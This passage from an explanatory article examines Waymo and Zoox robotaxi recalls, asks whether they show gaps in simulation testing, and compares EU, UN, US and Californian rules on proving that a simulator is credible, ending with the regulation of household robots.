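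Two further recalls involved cars that stopped correctly but moved off too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymos that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA has since begun investigating whether the remedy worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

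The other recall involves a police officer directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong reports that a Waymo stopped at the officer's signal, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the way ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software didn't always keep following an officer's command while the officer was hidden. A simulator would not reproduce this failure if it gave the software the command as a label at every moment, even when the officer was hidden.

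### Why a recall doesn't prove that a simulator missed the fault

There are several possible explanations for the flooded car in San Antonio. Waymo may never have simulated deep water on a fast road. It may have run that simulation and recorded a pass, either because the simulated car stopped or because the test allowed it to slow down and continue. An earlier version of the software may have passed before an update introduced the fault. Waymo may also have seen the failure in simulation and judged it too unlikely to delay the service. Only a simulated pass under matching conditions would be a missed failure in the sense used here, and even then the fault might lie in the test's rules rather than the simulated physics.

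The filings don't show which of these happened. In all three 2026 filings, Waymo and Zoox left blank the space on NHTSA's form for the cause of the defect, and they didn't mention simulation. Waymo did give some causes of the construction-zone events elsewhere.

The repeated failures are stronger evidence of gaps in testing than the first ones, because by July Waymo knew that closed freeway lanes were a problem and had presumably tested its new software on them before returning to the freeways. At least 11 more incidents followed, whatever mix of simulation, track tests and road tests it used. This suggests that the tests covered too few kinds of lane closure or gave wrong results for some of them, but it still doesn't show that the simulator was at fault.

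NHTSA could learn much more by also asking on the form whether the company had simulated the condition before the event, with which software version, and with what result. Over a few years, the answers would give outsiders their first rough count of failures on public roads that simulation had missed.

### Fewer crashes, but recurring faults

The recalls don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. An analysis of federal data reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. The newspaper also found that the vast majority of incidents cause no injuries (*Waymo pauses service ahead of San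 Francisco storms*, 2026). These analyses are a useful outside check, but a falling crash rate compares Waymo with its own past and can't confirm the 95% figure.

Self-driving cars can crash much less often than human drivers and still have a serious fault in one situation. Suppose human drivers would have 200 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have 10, which is 95% fewer. If closed lanes caused two more, Waymo's cars would still have 94% fewer. The 11 autumn incidents wouldn't affect the comparison because none was a crash, although a car travelling at speed among road workers could kill someone.

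Waymo's low crash rates are also weak evidence that its simulators are accurate. The cars' sensors, years of driving on real roads, help from remote staff and limits on where the cars operate could all contribute to those rates.

### What European regulators ask for

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers can use simulated tests as part of their evidence if they show that their simulation tools are credible. The credibility assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the purpose.

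A manufacturer that wants to use simulation to show that its car stops before deep water first has to define the simulator's intended use, including the tool's assumptions and limits and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A tool checked only for braking on dry roads couldn't support a claim about braking in heavy rain.

The manufacturer then needs validation data from paired trials, compared on a suitable measure such as stopping distance. It also has to record where its data came from. Ideally, the comparison would leave out any real stops that engineers used to tune the tyre model.

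The next step is to estimate the tool's error. Suppose the real car stops 1 metre further on than the simulated one on average, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.2 metres. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 98% of real stops will be no more than

$$1 + 2 \times 1.2 = 3.4 \text{ metres}$$

further on. A simulated car that stops 4 metres before the water therefore has about 0.6 metres to spare. One that stops 3 metres before it has passed in simulation, but the real car might end up in the water. The calculation covers only braking distance, so it wouldn't have caught the fault in San Antonio, where the car never tried to stop.

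Under the regulation, the manufacturer proposes how accurate its simulator has to be, and the authority judges whether that is good enough. It is reasonable not to set one error limit for every tool, since an error of half a metre matters more beside a pedestrian than on an empty road. But this approach also allows a weak standard, such as a high average correlation that hides missed failures.

Manufacturers also have to manage changes to their tools. If they replace the tyre model, they can repeat the braking comparison and probably skip the camera tests. Changes to a world model are harder to manage. Retraining it on new videos could change how it shows water, pedestrians and braking all at once, so a cautious manufacturer would repeat the whole comparison after each retraining.

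Simulation doesn't replace physical tests. The authority examines the manufacturer's evidence and also relies on tests of the real car on a track and on the road. A single safe run would not be enough, as in the Californian track tests of the Lincoln.

### UN rules and American practice

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and took effect in 2021, has a shorter version of the same requirement. Manufacturers can use simulation for situations that are hard to stage, but they must show that the tool is valid for those situations and compare its results with physical tests.

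A broader UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. A UN working group agreed on a draft in January 2026, and a vote is planned for June. Such regulations take effect at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so even with prompt adoption, this one would start in early 2027. The United States isn't part of the agreement behind these regulations. It belongs to a separate one that requires each country to write the shared rules into its own law.

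American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when it finds a defect. No federal rule requires manufacturers to prove that a simulator is credible before they rely on it. That could change. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA wants to complete competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's current term ends. If those standards only list what a car must be able to do, they could still leave open whether manufacturers must prove that their simulators are credible.

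States can be stricter. California requires permits for driverless cars, and in April it approved rules that let police cite the companies for traffic violations (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Before it lifts the freeway ban, the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If Waymo offers simulated results, the DMV could reasonably ask for the same things a European authority would. It could start by asking whether the simulator reproduces the October and November failures when it runs the software the cars used then.

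### Robots in homes

Makers of household and humanoid robots have no comparable duty to prove that their simulators are credible. The closest European law is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines, including risks from behaviour that changes as the machine learns. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, manufacturers must describe in the technical file what the system can and cannot do and how they developed, tested and validated it. An outside body must assess some machines whose safety functions use software that changes itself through machine learning.

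An assessor could use the technical file to question a simulated test, but the regulation has nothing like the detailed credibility assessment for automated vehicles. It also excludes household appliances that fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, so the dish robot's maker would first have to work out whether its robot counts as machinery or as an appliance. In the United States, no federal agency approves a household robot before it goes on sale.

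Household robots may also produce less evidence of failures that simulation missed. Waymo and Zoox own all the cars they recalled, so they can review events across the whole fleet. A family that buys a dish robot may switch off its data connection, or sweep up a broken glass without telling anyone. To correct its simulator, the maker needs reports of such failures, collected with the owners' consent.
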